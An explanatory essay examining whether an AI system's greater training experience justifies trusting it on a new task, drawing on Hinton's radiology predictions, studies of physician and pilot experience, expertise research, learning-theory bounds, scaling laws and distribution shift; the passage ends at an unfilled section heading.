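# Is more training experience a sound reason to trust an AI system in a new task?

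## Why would more experience be a reason to trust an AI system?

Most AI systems in use today learned their behaviour from examples. To make a program that finds tumours on scans or translates sentences, engineers ran it on a great many scans or sentences and adjusted it automatically until its answers were mostly right, rather than writing out the rules themselves. An image-reading tool for hospitals may have learned from several hundred thousand X-rays, and a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, from more text than anyone could read in a hundred lifetimes.

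People who favour wider use of AI systems often argue that a system deserves trust in a task because it has learned from very many examples. This is the *argument from experience*. It matters most for a *new task*, because where measurements of the system exist, people can look at those instead. A new task is one on which nobody has measured the system, including a familiar task under changed conditions.

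Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for research on artificial intelligence, gave the best-known version of the argument in a May 2023 PBS NewsHour interview (Bennett and Cuevas 2023). Asked what uses he had once had in mind for the technology, he chose medicine. He asked whether you would rather go to a family doctor who has treated a few thousand people or to one who has seen "a few hundred million patients", including many with your rare disease.

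Much of the comparison's persuasiveness comes from the rare disease. If a condition affects one person in 100,000, a doctor with 3,000 patients will probably never see it, while 300 million patients would include about 3,000 cases. Other things being equal, nobody would choose the first doctor. But Hinton assumes that other things are equal by making both candidates family doctors. Both presumably examine people and find out later whether the treatment worked, so they differ only in how many patients they have seen, whereas a doctor and a piece of software differ in other ways too.

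### The radiology forecast

Hinton had already drawn a bolder conclusion from the same idea. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. His reason was that it "can get a lot more experience", according to a slightly paraphrased quotation that a commenter posted in the online thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers no pushback from the two other leading researchers on stage, and admits in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that he found the argument compelling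 himself.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over reading images, from his prescription, that we should stop training radiologists. The prescription proved to be bad advice. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, and that they were in short supply and earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* (2025) reports that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic rose from around 260 to more than 400 while the radiology department adopted more than 250 AI models.

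Staffing figures are only weak evidence about the argument from experience, though, because reading images is a minority of a radiologist's job. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) cites a 2012 study of three hospitals where it took up 36% of radiologists' time. A hospital could hire more radiologists every year and still own software that reads scans better than they do.

So the prediction needs to be tested separately, and it failed one test around the five-year mark. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* (Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues, 2022) tested a commercial tool whose developer had trained it on more than 600,000 radiographs. The tool took ten mock versions of one part of the examination that British radiologists must pass, each with 30 images and a pass mark of 27. Twenty-six radiologists who had passed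 the real examination within the past year took the same mock exams. The tool could not interpret 41 of the 300 images. With those left out, it was right on 79.5% and passed two mock exams, while the average radiologist was right on 84.8% and passed four. When the researchers marked the missing answers as wrong, as an examiner would for a human candidate, the tool's accuracy fell to 68.7% and it passed none. The study tested only one product on mock exams, so it shows little about AI in general. Still, the radiologists did better on average, even though the tool had almost certainly learned from more radiographs than any of them had seen.

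Hinton's prediction looks better after ten years. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* (2026) concludes that he was right about image reading, where software now matches or exceeds human performance. Blackstone's *AI Reads First* (2026) describes a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women in which using AI as the first reader found 29% more breast cancers and cut radiologists' reading by 44%, without increasing false alarms. But AI systems still have odd weaknesses. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven frontier systems on 32 real patient cases, each with a feature known to defeat pattern-matching, and found that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. Because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, the result doesn't show how often the models fail in ordinary work.

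Hinton has revised his forecast that AI would replace radiologists more than once. In 2023 he said deep learning would need another 10 or 15 years to match them, as a radiology resident recounted in The New Republic in 2024. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* summarizes his position as wrong on timing but not direction. He told Warr (2026), in *Healthcare Is AI's Hardest Test*, that he had also misjudged the economics. Healthcare is "a very elastic market", he said, so people use more care when it gets cheaper. He went furthest in a June 2026 podcast interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called the forecast "a bad prediction" and explained that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who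 interpreted scans all day and never talked to people. But he still argued that the software will keep improving and radiologists won't, because the systems "can see a lot more data than the radiologists".

### How a model learns from examples

A *training example* usually pairs an input with the answer the model should give. For a pneumonia detector, the input is a chest X-ray and the answer is a label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the answer is the text that came next.

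The model is a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, loosely comparable to the strengths of the connections between nerve cells. These numbers start out more or less random, and so do the outputs. A training program feeds in a batch of examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with batch after batch, often for weeks. Engineers could delete every example afterwards, because the adjusted numbers are all the experience that the model keeps.

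Low error on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, since it can memorise the examples. Developers therefore test the model on examples they kept out of training, which is called a *held-out test*. The ImageNet challenge, which made neural networks well known in 2012, used this kind of test. WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* says that contestants trained their models on millions of images sorted into thousands of categories, and the models then had to classify new images.

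Held-out cases normally come from the same collection as the training cases, so they share its *training distribution*, the mix of cases and their relative frequencies. Mousa describes radiology collections that include only scans with an unambiguous diagnosis and exclude those that are blurry, too dark or shot at an odd angle. These collections also tend to have fewer cases from children, women and ethnic minorities. Another hundred thousand scans picked by the same rules would increase the count without filling these gaps. *Training experience* therefore needs to be measured by both amount and variety, and a figure such as "600,000 radiographs" gives only the amount.

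### The inference, step by step

Written out, the argument from experience runs like this:

1. A system with more training experience performs better.
2. Its better performance carries over to the new task.
3. So people can trust the system in the new task.

Step 1 has a lot behind it. Advocates such as Hinton stress, in University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, that neural networks grow more accurate as they take in more examples, and on held-out tests that is generally so. (Learning theory makes the point precise, on the condition that the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.)

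Step 2 is the one to worry about. Someone who has driven for twenty years in Phoenix faces the same task in a new place when they rent a car in Oslo in January, but a different task when they ride a motorcycle. Their driving experience would help a good deal in Oslo and rather less on the motorcycle, and nobody could work out how much it would help in either case from the number of years alone.

Radiology software encounters both kinds of novelty. Another hospital has different scanners, patients and record-keeping habits. Any such difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets in use is called a *distribution shift*, and Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on other hospitals' data. The mock examinations included the other kind of novelty, like the motorcycle. The tool's developer had trained it to find seven kinds of abnormality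 in chest and musculoskeletal images, but the examinations also included images of skulls, spines and abdomens, which it was not certified to read.

Performance does sometimes carry over to new data. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a model for detecting prostate cancer that reached an AUC of 89% in external validation, which uses data from outside the set used to develop the model. (The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without.) This is good evidence for step 2 in one case, but it came from measuring the model's performance and could not have come from the size of the training set.

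Step 3 is also imprecise in another way, because "trust" can mean three different claims. The weakest is that the system will do better than a less trained one. This doesn't require either system to keep its score on the new task, only that the more trained system still scores higher. If two versions of a tool both lose 15 points at a new hospital, the one with more training is still ahead, and a hospital that must choose between them has a reason to choose it.

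Claiming that the system will beat a human also requires a common scale for measuring both, and counting examples doesn't provide one, as the 600,000 radiographs showed. People who can back this claim have usually tested the two against each other. In a controlled simulation, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Even a direct comparison can mislead. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) revisits earlier work on chest X-rays in which models scored 0.60 and radiologists 0.62 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. Such close averages can hide a real gap between a weak model and an expert, because they include images on which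 the radiologists who supplied the reference answers disagreed among themselves, and nobody can score well on those.

Another claim is that the system is good enough to rely on, which is what a patient wants to know. Outperforming a human does not establish this. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that finds 95% of the nodules on lung scans where radiologists find 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the tool misses 50 and the radiologists miss 100. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 5 of the same nodules, so a hospital that replaced its radiologists with the tool would miss ten times as many as one that used both. In practice, the misses will overlap somewhat and radiologists may defer to the software, so the gain from using both is smaller. A clinic with no radiologist, however, might sensibly rely on a tool that performs worse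 than specialists.

Whether a system is good enough also depends on both its capability and its reliability. *Capability* is how often a system succeeds on average at a kind of task. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably it succeeds, including under small changes, and how bad its failures are. In a study by Shelmerdine and colleagues, the tool misread 14 of the 148 images that more than nine in ten radiologists read correctly, but it correctly read 10 of the 20 that most radiologists misread. A doctor who knew only the tool's overall accuracy would not know that it could misread easy images. Nina Kottler, a medical AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that users of a tool that is right 95% of the time need to know if it will be wrong on 30% of scans when the patient has moved in the scanner. Users who know this can check those scans themselves.

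### Whose experience it is

In his question, Hinton treats a patient whom a doctor has seen and a patient in a training set as the same unit of experience. *Radiologists versus Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of COVID-19 diagnosis, explicitly equates a network's experience with the number of examples used to train it, and compares training on huge numbers of images to a senior doctor's years of practice. Because the training set was medium-sized, the researchers chose one radiologist with ten years in the field and one with two. Yet the paper defines human experience as the knowledge a person gains while learning *and performing* a task, and most models never perform a task during training.

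The model learns mostly from records of other people's cases. Other people decided that the patient needed a scan and wrote the label. A radiologist who suspects a tumour can ask for another view or ring the referring doctor, and may hear a week later that the biopsy found nothing. The model gets only the scan and the label. Mousa notes that labels typically rest on a consensus of two or three experts or on a pathology result, so the label is often an opinion. A model trained on expert labels learns to agree with experts, even when they are wrong. Pathology results are better labels because they record what turned out to be true, although someone else still acted on them.

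Records also omit whatever no one wrote down. In *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (about Digital Health, 2026), Isaac Kohane, the editor of the journal *NEJM AI*, said that AI can't recognise the cues in a patient's posture and body language. Doctors pick up these cues without counting them as data. But software can examine every pixel of every image without getting tired, and no doctor can draw on a hundred million charts. The gap between a doctor's experience and a model's also varies with the job. It was probably about as small as it gets for Hinton's former student, who worked alone with his scans.

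The exception is reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Programs have learned chess and Go by playing against themselves, and developers now train language models partly by having them write code and then running it to see whether it works. This is much closer to practice, because the system gets feedback on its own choices. But that feedback reflects only what the score measures. In chess, the score records who won, which is the aim of the game. In medicine, nobody would let an untrained system try out treatments on real patients, so it has to practise on simulated patients or old records, and a treatment that works on a simulated patient may not work on a real one.

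## Does experience predict competence in doctors and pilots?

Hinton's question about the two family doctors is persuasive because most people believe that a more experienced doctor is a better one. The argument from experience applies that belief to software, so we should check how well it holds for people. Doctors and pilots are convenient to check because their employers and licensing bodies record their years of work, cases and flight hours.

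### Years in practice

*Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers studies from 1966 to mid-2004 that compared doctors' knowledge or quality of care with their years in practice, or with their age as a proxy. The 59 articles contained 62 sets of results. In 32 of these, performance got worse with experience on every outcome, and in another 13 it got worse on some outcomes and showed no link on the rest. Thirteen showed no link, and in two, performance improved with experience at first and then declined. More experienced doctors did better in the remaining two, though in one of these only on some outcomes.

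The results were most one-sided for knowledge, which fell with experience in all 12 studies. One of them surveyed 1,211 doctors about heart attack treatments. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in the drugs that trials had shown to improve survival, such as aspirin, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. Older doctors also followed guidelines less closely in 15 of 24 studies of diagnosis, screening and prevention, and on at least some measures in 14 of 19 studies of treatment.

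Only seven studies looked at what happened to patients. In the strongest, which covered 39,007 people in hospital with heart attacks, mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated, after adjusting for how ill the patients were and how many patients each doctor saw. But the standard error was 0.27%, so the estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

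Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors' knowledge goes out of date as medicine changes. Seeing more patients does little to fix this. A doctor who had given lidocaine to 200 people would have seen most of them survive, but couldn't have known how many would have survived without it.

*Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (Ajmi and Aase, 2021), a later review, is more favourable to experience. It covered studies from June 2004 to November 2020 and found 63 sets of results. More experience was associated with better care on at least some measures in 27 of them and with worse care in 14, while 22 showed no link. Ajmi and Aase concluded that experience had no clear association with quality overall. On safety, though, experienced doctors did better in six of 11 studies and worse in none.

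Ajmi and Aase offer two reasons why their results differ from those of the 2005 review. Many of the older doctors in the earlier studies had trained before evidence-based medicine became standard, so some of the decline may have been specific to their generation. The earlier studies also relied heavily on tests of knowledge and on doctors' own reports of what they did, whereas most of the later ones measured patients' health. When Ajmi and Aase compared only the studies of health outcomes, the two reviews' results were closer.

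The safety studies also suggest that much of the benefit comes early. In the largest study of childbirth, complication rates fell by 0.21% for each year of a doctor's first decade after training, by 0.11% a year in the second decade and by 0.05% a year in the third. In an emergency department, reviewers judged whether the doctor had made a thinking error in each of 829 cases with a bad outcome. Doctors with at least a year and a half of experience were about a third less likely to have made one.

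The most recent review, *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the answer depends on the type of work. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, though the differences were inconsistent and often insignificant. In non-surgical care, patients of younger doctors did better, but only three studies looked at this. All 17 studies were observational, and the reviewers judged the risk of bias to be severe or critical in seven. One plausible explanation is that surgery depends more on manual skill, which improves with practice, while non-surgical care depends more on knowing the current treatment.

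Even a solid average would be a poor guide to an individual doctor. Ajmi and Aase note that several studies found large differences between doctors that neither age nor years of experience explained. Testing what doctors know measures their competence more directly. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 general internists in the United States. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on a knowledge assessment were significantly less likely to receive care of little benefit. An earlier study of 41,773 generalists, which Ajmi and Aase include, found that older doctors provided more of such care.

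### The same operation, many times

Years in practice are a crude measure of experience, since a doctor can spend them on paperwork or on a different kind of patient. The number of times a surgeon has done a particular operation is much closer to a count of a model's training examples, and the evidence that this kind of experience helps is considerably stronger. Of 51 studies that tracked the case volumes of individual surgeons, 44 found significantly better results at higher volumes. Surgeons stopped improving after 25 to 750 operations, depending on the procedure and on what the researchers measured.

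Some studies separate caseload from years of experience. One study included by Ajmi and Aase examined 356 cardiologists who open blocked heart arteries. Those with higher caseloads had fewer deaths per 100 cases, while years since medical school made no difference. BoardVitals' *Study: Is Less Experience Better for the Patient?* similarly reports that general hospital patients had higher mortality under older doctors than under younger ones, except where the doctor treated large numbers of patients.

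The link between how often a surgeon performs an operation and how patients fare is stronger for some operations than for others. *Relationship between surgeon volume and outcomes*, a review of earlier reviews, reports clear evidence that patients of higher-volume surgeons have better outcomes after weight-loss surgery, including lower mortality. In bowel surgery, it reports a link between volume and survival for colon cancer but no statistically significant link for rectal cancer. So a patient who wants to use this evidence needs to know how often the surgeon performs the specific operation they need.

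Researchers have also long disputed what causes the link. Luft, Hunt and Maerki (1987), in *The Volume-Outcome Relationship*, used hospital data to examine two explanations and found signs of both. One is that practice makes perfect. The other is selective referral, in which good results attract patients because family doctors send people to the surgeons and hospitals they think well of. Either would produce the same correlation. A third possibility is that busy surgeons get healthier patients. *Relationship between surgeon's volume and outcomes* (2002) reviewed a hundred original papers and five reviews but reached no firm conclusion, largely because few studies had adjusted properly for how ill the patients were.

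For a common operation, a busy surgeon is the better choice whether high volume is mostly a sign of talent or the practice itself made the surgeon good. The explanation matters more when the operation is new to the surgeon. Some talent should carry over, but it is less clear how much 400 repetitions of one procedure would help with another.

Software has a problem similar to selective referral. The companies with the most data often also have the best engineers and the most computing power, so a buyer can't tell from comparing products how much the data contributed. But developers can train the same model on a tenth of the examples and measure how much worse it performs, an experiment nobody could do with surgeons. This shows whether the extra examples caused the better performance, but only on tasks where they test both versions.

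### Flight hours

Pilots have a more exact measure of experience than doctors do, because they log every hour in the air. Regulators and airlines have long treated total flight hours as a sign of skill, and since 2013 US law has generally required new airline co-pilots to have 1,500.

Todd and Thomas (2013), in *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment*, tested this for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau with records from three airlines. They compared the marks of co-pilots and relief pilots who had fewer than 1,500 hours with the marks of those who had more. The marks came from simulator checks, where pilots handled problems such as an engine failure, and line checks, where an examiner watched them on normal flights. Examiners gave marks from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 1 as below standard, 2 or 3 as meeting it, and 4 or 5 as exceeding it.

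Every pilot ended up proficient, although some at one airline failed items on a line check and had to fly another. High-hour and low-hour pilots differed in how many exceeded the standard, and these differences varied considerably between airlines. At the first airline, 88% of the high-hour pilots exceeded it on an engine failure in cruise, against 74% of the low-hour pilots. At the second, high-hour pilots did better on all seven of the general skills that examiners marked in the simulator. At the third, most of the technical marks were similar. The two groups differed at all three airlines only in leadership and situation awareness (keeping track of what the aircraft and its surroundings are doing).

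Todd and Thomas conclude that there was no evidence that the low-hour pilots were less competent. That is fair if competent means good enough to pass, but some of the gaps above the pass mark were large. At the second airline, 69% of high-hour pilots exceeded the standard for handling the aircraft, compared with 16% of low-hour pilots. Examiners may have caused part of this gap. Todd and Thomas warn that an examiner may give a newcomer a 3 for flying that would earn a senior pilot a 4, and the low-hour marks at this airline did seem to stop at 3. But four of the airline's 19 low-hour pilots had to repeat a landing with one engine out, compared with five of 150 high-hour pilots. That difference is harder to attribute to the examiners, though four pilots is a small number.

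Results from the same airline also suggest that extra hours eventually stop mattering much. It had hired some pilots as cadets, straight from flight school, and others after long careers elsewhere. Five years after joining, the cadets had about 4,000 hours on average and the others about 11,000. In the simulator, the cadets tended to score slightly lower overall, but the two groups differed significantly only on teamwork in the cockpit, and only at a looser threshold for significance.

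An earlier study by the same two researchers found even less difference in routine flying. *A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that observers on 287 airline flights found no significant difference in technical performance between low-hour and high-hour pilots. Low-hour co-pilots did switch off the autopilot later when landing, at 655 feet on average, compared with 1,168 feet for the others. But captains may have taken the harder flights themselves when flying with a junior colleague.

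In the United States, the Pilot Source Study has tracked how newly hired co-pilots perform in training at regional airlines. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Pilot Source Study 2018*, analysed 9,776 of them and found that those with 1,500 flight hours or fewer were among the most successful groups, meaning that over 90% finished and they needed at most one extra training session. Smith, Bjerke and colleagues (2016), in *Pilot Source Study 2015*, had found the same pattern among 6,734 pilots. In the two earlier rounds, pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours needed the least extra training in 2010 but more than others in 2012. Pilots with over 1,500 hours did not do best in any round.

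Flying more probably doesn't make people worse at learning to fly an airliner. The high-hour recruits differed in other ways. After the law changed, about 60% of new recruits had graduated more than five years earlier, which suggests that many were changing careers or returning to flying after a break. Some pilots with 4,000 hours who apply for a junior job at a regional airline may also have been turned down by bigger airlines. The researchers took flight hours mostly from the pilots' own applications, and the organisation behind the 2018 round accredits flight programmes whose graduates rank well in the results. The researchers also measured how pilots did in training, not how safely they flew. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2017) states that it makes no predictions about how the pilots would later perform in airline service.

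Accident records give more support to the idea that flight hours predict competence. In *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement*, Qiang, Rebok and colleagues (2003) followed commuter plane and air taxi pilots for about ten years. According to Todd and Thomas's summary, pilots with under 5,000 hours had nearly twice the accident risk of those with more, and the risk levelled off at around 10,000 hours. ScienceBlog's *Older pilots OK to fly, study shows* reports a slightly larger benefit, with pilots above 5,000 hours having less than half the crash risk. The study covered 3,306 pilots but only 66 crashes, and this kind of flying has a fatal crash rate 10 to 45 times that of major airlines. For private and other non-airline pilots in the United States, Knecht (2015), in *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours*, estimated that risk may stay relatively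 high well beyond 2,000 hours before levelling off.

These results can all be true. A check flight covers a known list of manoeuvres that pilots have prepared for, but accidents often begin with something that was not on the list. Checks are therefore better at measuring capability than reliability, and flying hours may build reliability in ways that a pass mark doesn't measure. Airlines also select their recruits and train them intensively, which may make up for missing hours in a way that private pilots can't.

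Todd and Thomas describe a 2006 experiment by Wiggins and Bollwerk in which the hours pilots had flown in the previous 90 days predicted good in-flight decisions better than their total hours did. An earlier study by Wiggins and O'Hare found that experience of the specific task was a better predictor than total experience.

A 1986 study by Salvatore and colleagues, also in Todd and Thomas's review, is the nearest thing in this literature to a test on a new task. It found that airline pilots flying small private planes had fewer fatal accidents than private pilots who had spent a comparable amount of time in such planes, so a good part of their skill carried over. But nearly half of the airline pilots' fatal accidents happened during aerobatics, often in a type of aircraft they had little experience flying. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that experience had also made pilots more willing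 to take on risky flying.

### When practice produces good judgement

Psychologists have an explanation for why practice helps much more in some jobs than in others. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often good. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback.

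Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some can tell that a baby has an infection before blood tests show it. People who forecast politics decades ahead don't meet the first, so more years of experience won't help them. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about a doctor in the early twentieth century who was remarkably good at predicting which of his patients would get typhoid. He got plenty of feedback, and it seemed to confirm his skill every time, but he was spreading the disease himself by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between.

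The two conditions fit the medical evidence fairly well. A surgeon who nicks a blood vessel finds out at once, but a doctor who prescribes a useless drug may never find out. Kahneman later wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that anaesthetists see the effects of their actions within minutes, while radiologists hear little about whether their diagnoses were right or what disease they missed. If he is right, the radiologists in Hinton's forecast had been learning under rather poor conditions.

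Kahneman and Klein add a warning that experts are often good at some parts of their job and bad at others, and can't reliably tell which from how confident they feel. An outsider needs some other way to find out. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where he asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

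- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree
- what people who assess experts think of them, including through credentials
- whether the expert has interests that could bias the answer
- the expert's track record.

Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these. He argues that people who don't understand a subject can still judge an expert's answers, because many answers become easy to check later. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on that date. Similarly, a patient who doesn't know why a radiologist suspects cancer can understand how often biopsies have confirmed the radiologist's suspicions.

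He is more careful about agreement. If a hundred people believe something only because they all trust the same teacher, their agreement is no better evidence than the teacher's word alone. The same goes for AI models trained on the same scans, which are likely to share mistakes as well as correct answers.

### Which conditions does a trained model meet?

The regularity of the environment depends on the task, so it is the same for a model as for a person. But a model may learn more from a weakly regular environment. Kahneman and Klein accept that simple statistical formulas often beat experts when cues are faint, because the formulas use cues that people miss and use them consistently. This supports Hinton's view, and more examples should help, since detecting a faint cue takes many cases.

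During training, a model gets an immediate correction on every example, which is far more feedback than a working radiologist gets. But a label that is only another doctor's opinion can be mistaken, and then the model, like the typhoid doctor, learns from feedback that is quick and clear but wrong.

Most models also stop learning from their cases once they are in use. Like the older doctors in the 2005 review, an unchanged model has knowledge that was current when its training ended. A model is easier to correct than a doctor, though, because a developer can retrain it and send the new version to every hospital in a week.

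Kahneman and Klein's conditions support trust in an expert's judgements about the environment in which the expert practised. They support trust in a new task only as far as the same cues still predict the same things. The airline pilots could rely on familiar cues for most flying in small planes, but apparently not for aerobatics. Similarly, when a model trained on adult chest X-rays is used on children's, some cues will still predict the same things and others may not.

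Goldman's list also gives little support to the argument from experience, because the size of a training set is no more a track record than the number of textbooks a doctor has read. Held-out tests are closer to the kind of track record he means, and an operating record is closer still, but the model has neither on a new task. A hospital can still look at the model's record on similar tasks, ask independent specialists for their opinion of it, and remember that the figure for training examples usually comes from the company selling the tool. It can also run the model on its own patients for a few months without acting on the output, and compare the answers with what the doctors later found.

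## What do more examples guarantee, and on what assumption?

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule found from examples will work on new cases. It supports step 1 of the argument from experience, that a system with more training experience performs better. But its basic theorem depends on an assumption that usually does not hold for a new task.

### The basic bound

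Suppose a developer wants a program that detects pneumonia on X-rays, and has a fixed list of candidate rules, *H*, to choose from. Training means trying every rule on *n* labelled examples and keeping the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Each rule has a *training error*, the share of those examples it gets wrong, and a *true error*, the share it would get wrong over all the cases it could be given. The developer sees only the training error and wants to know how far it might be from the true error.

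Estimating a single rule's error rate from examples is like estimating a coin's bias by tossing it, as Seldin explains in *Machine Learning* (2025). A fair coin can land heads 1,000 times in a row, but the chance of such a misleading sample shrinks exponentially with the number of tosses. Suppose n examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as new cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the rule's error rate on those examples differs from its expected error rate on new cases by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

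Choosing among many rules adds a risk. Seldin compares it to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough bad archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. To allow for this, we add up the chances of a misleading result over all the rules, which gives at most |H| × 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this total equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list satisfies

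$$|\text{true error} - \text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a million rules and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.5. With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is 0.03, so there is a 95% chance that every rule's training error is within 3 percentage points of its true error. With a million examples, the margin is 0.3 points. The number of rules matters much less because it only enters through the logarithm. With 10,000 examples and only one rule, the margin would still be 1.4 points.

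The bound limits the gap between training error and true error, but it doesn't make either of them small. If every rule on the list is poor, a million examples will let us measure their errors precisely, but those errors will still be large. The bound does imply that the chosen rule's true error is within two margins of the best rule's, because the chosen rule's training error can be too low by at most one margin and the best rule's can be too high by at most one. Two margins is 6 points with 10,000 examples and 0.6 points with a million, which makes step 1 precise.

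A neural network with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, each counted as a rule. With a million examples, the formula gives a margin of several thousand percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes a refined bound that replaces the number of possible rules with, roughly, the compressed file size of the trained model. If a model compresses to one megabyte, a billion independent examples give a margin of about 5 points. Researchers have calculated meaningful bounds of this kind even for models with billions of parameters, so a network's size alone doesn't rule out a useful guarantee.

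### The assumption of one distribution

The bound assumes that the training examples and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Tosses of one coin, for example, help estimate that coin's bias but not the bias of a different coin.

Seldin describes two ways the assumption can fail. First, the examples may not be independent. For instance, 10,000 scans of 500 patients hold less information than scans of 10,000 patients, because two scans of the same person look alike. Second, the new cases may come from a different distribution, and then the training error estimates the error on the old distribution rather than the new one. In the formula, *n* includes only examples drawn from the distribution of cases on which people will use the model, so 600,000 radiographs from a different distribution strictly add nothing to *n*.

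Acting on a model's predictions can also break the assumption. Seldin gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a computer network. If engineers reroute traffic based on its predictions, the predictions stop being true.

### Scaling laws

The bound is a worst case, and trained networks usually do better. To find out how much data helps in practice, researchers train similar models on different amounts of it and plot the results. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, give the usual form of the curve:

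$$L(D) = E + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

Here *L* is the test loss. For a language model, this is a penalty for giving the true next word a low probability, averaged over text not used in training. *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, since some words are unpredictable, and *B* and β are constants fitted to the measurements. If β is 0.5, which is about what Barkeshli and colleagues found for small language models, four times as much data halves the gap between *L* and *E*. If β is 0.1, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as much data.

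These *scaling laws* have held for many image and language tasks as the data grew by several orders of magnitude, and they are the best practical evidence for step 1. But they are curves fitted to measurements, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against treating them as a universal theorem, because the slope can differ from one range to another.

Scaling laws also describe average loss on data like the training data. For example, Barkeshli and colleagues generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links and trained small language models on random walks through it. The loss followed a smooth scaling law. The models only had to learn a table of how likely each point is to come after any other, and more walks make that table more accurate. But the old walks would not help predict new ones if the links were redrawn at random.

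The average also gives each kind of case the weight it had in training. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) explains scaling as models learning rarer and rarer patterns as their resources grow. This can't be the whole explanation, since the random network produced a scaling law without a mix of common and rare patterns. But the explanation fits natural data well, and it implies that a pattern found in one training case per million has almost no effect on the loss, even if the pattern is common where someone wants to use the model.

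According to *LLMs on the Line* (2025), the choice of training data has the largest effect on how a language model's lower loss on one body of text carries over to another. Success at specific tasks is harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-analysed existing results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases.

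### Three kinds of shift

To describe what can change between two settings, write *x* for an input, such as a scan, and *y* for the right answer. Then p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define three kinds of shift:

- *Covariate shift*: p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Their example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night.
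- *Label shift*: p(y) changes but p(x|y) stays the same. A disease may be more common in one city than in another while looking the same on a scan.
- *Concept shift*: p(y|x) changes but p(x) stays the same. If doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, a patient with a reading of 135 has the condition from that day on.

Even label shift can make most of a good detector's alarms false. Suppose a detector flags 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, 90% of its alarms are correct. If 1% are sick, only about 8% are correct, although neither the detector nor the disease has changed.

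Covariate shift is in principle the mildest of the three, because the right answer to every input stays the same. A model that had learned p(y|x) perfectly for every possible input would be unaffected, but in practice a model learns it well only for the kinds of input that were common enough in training.

### A bound for a new setting

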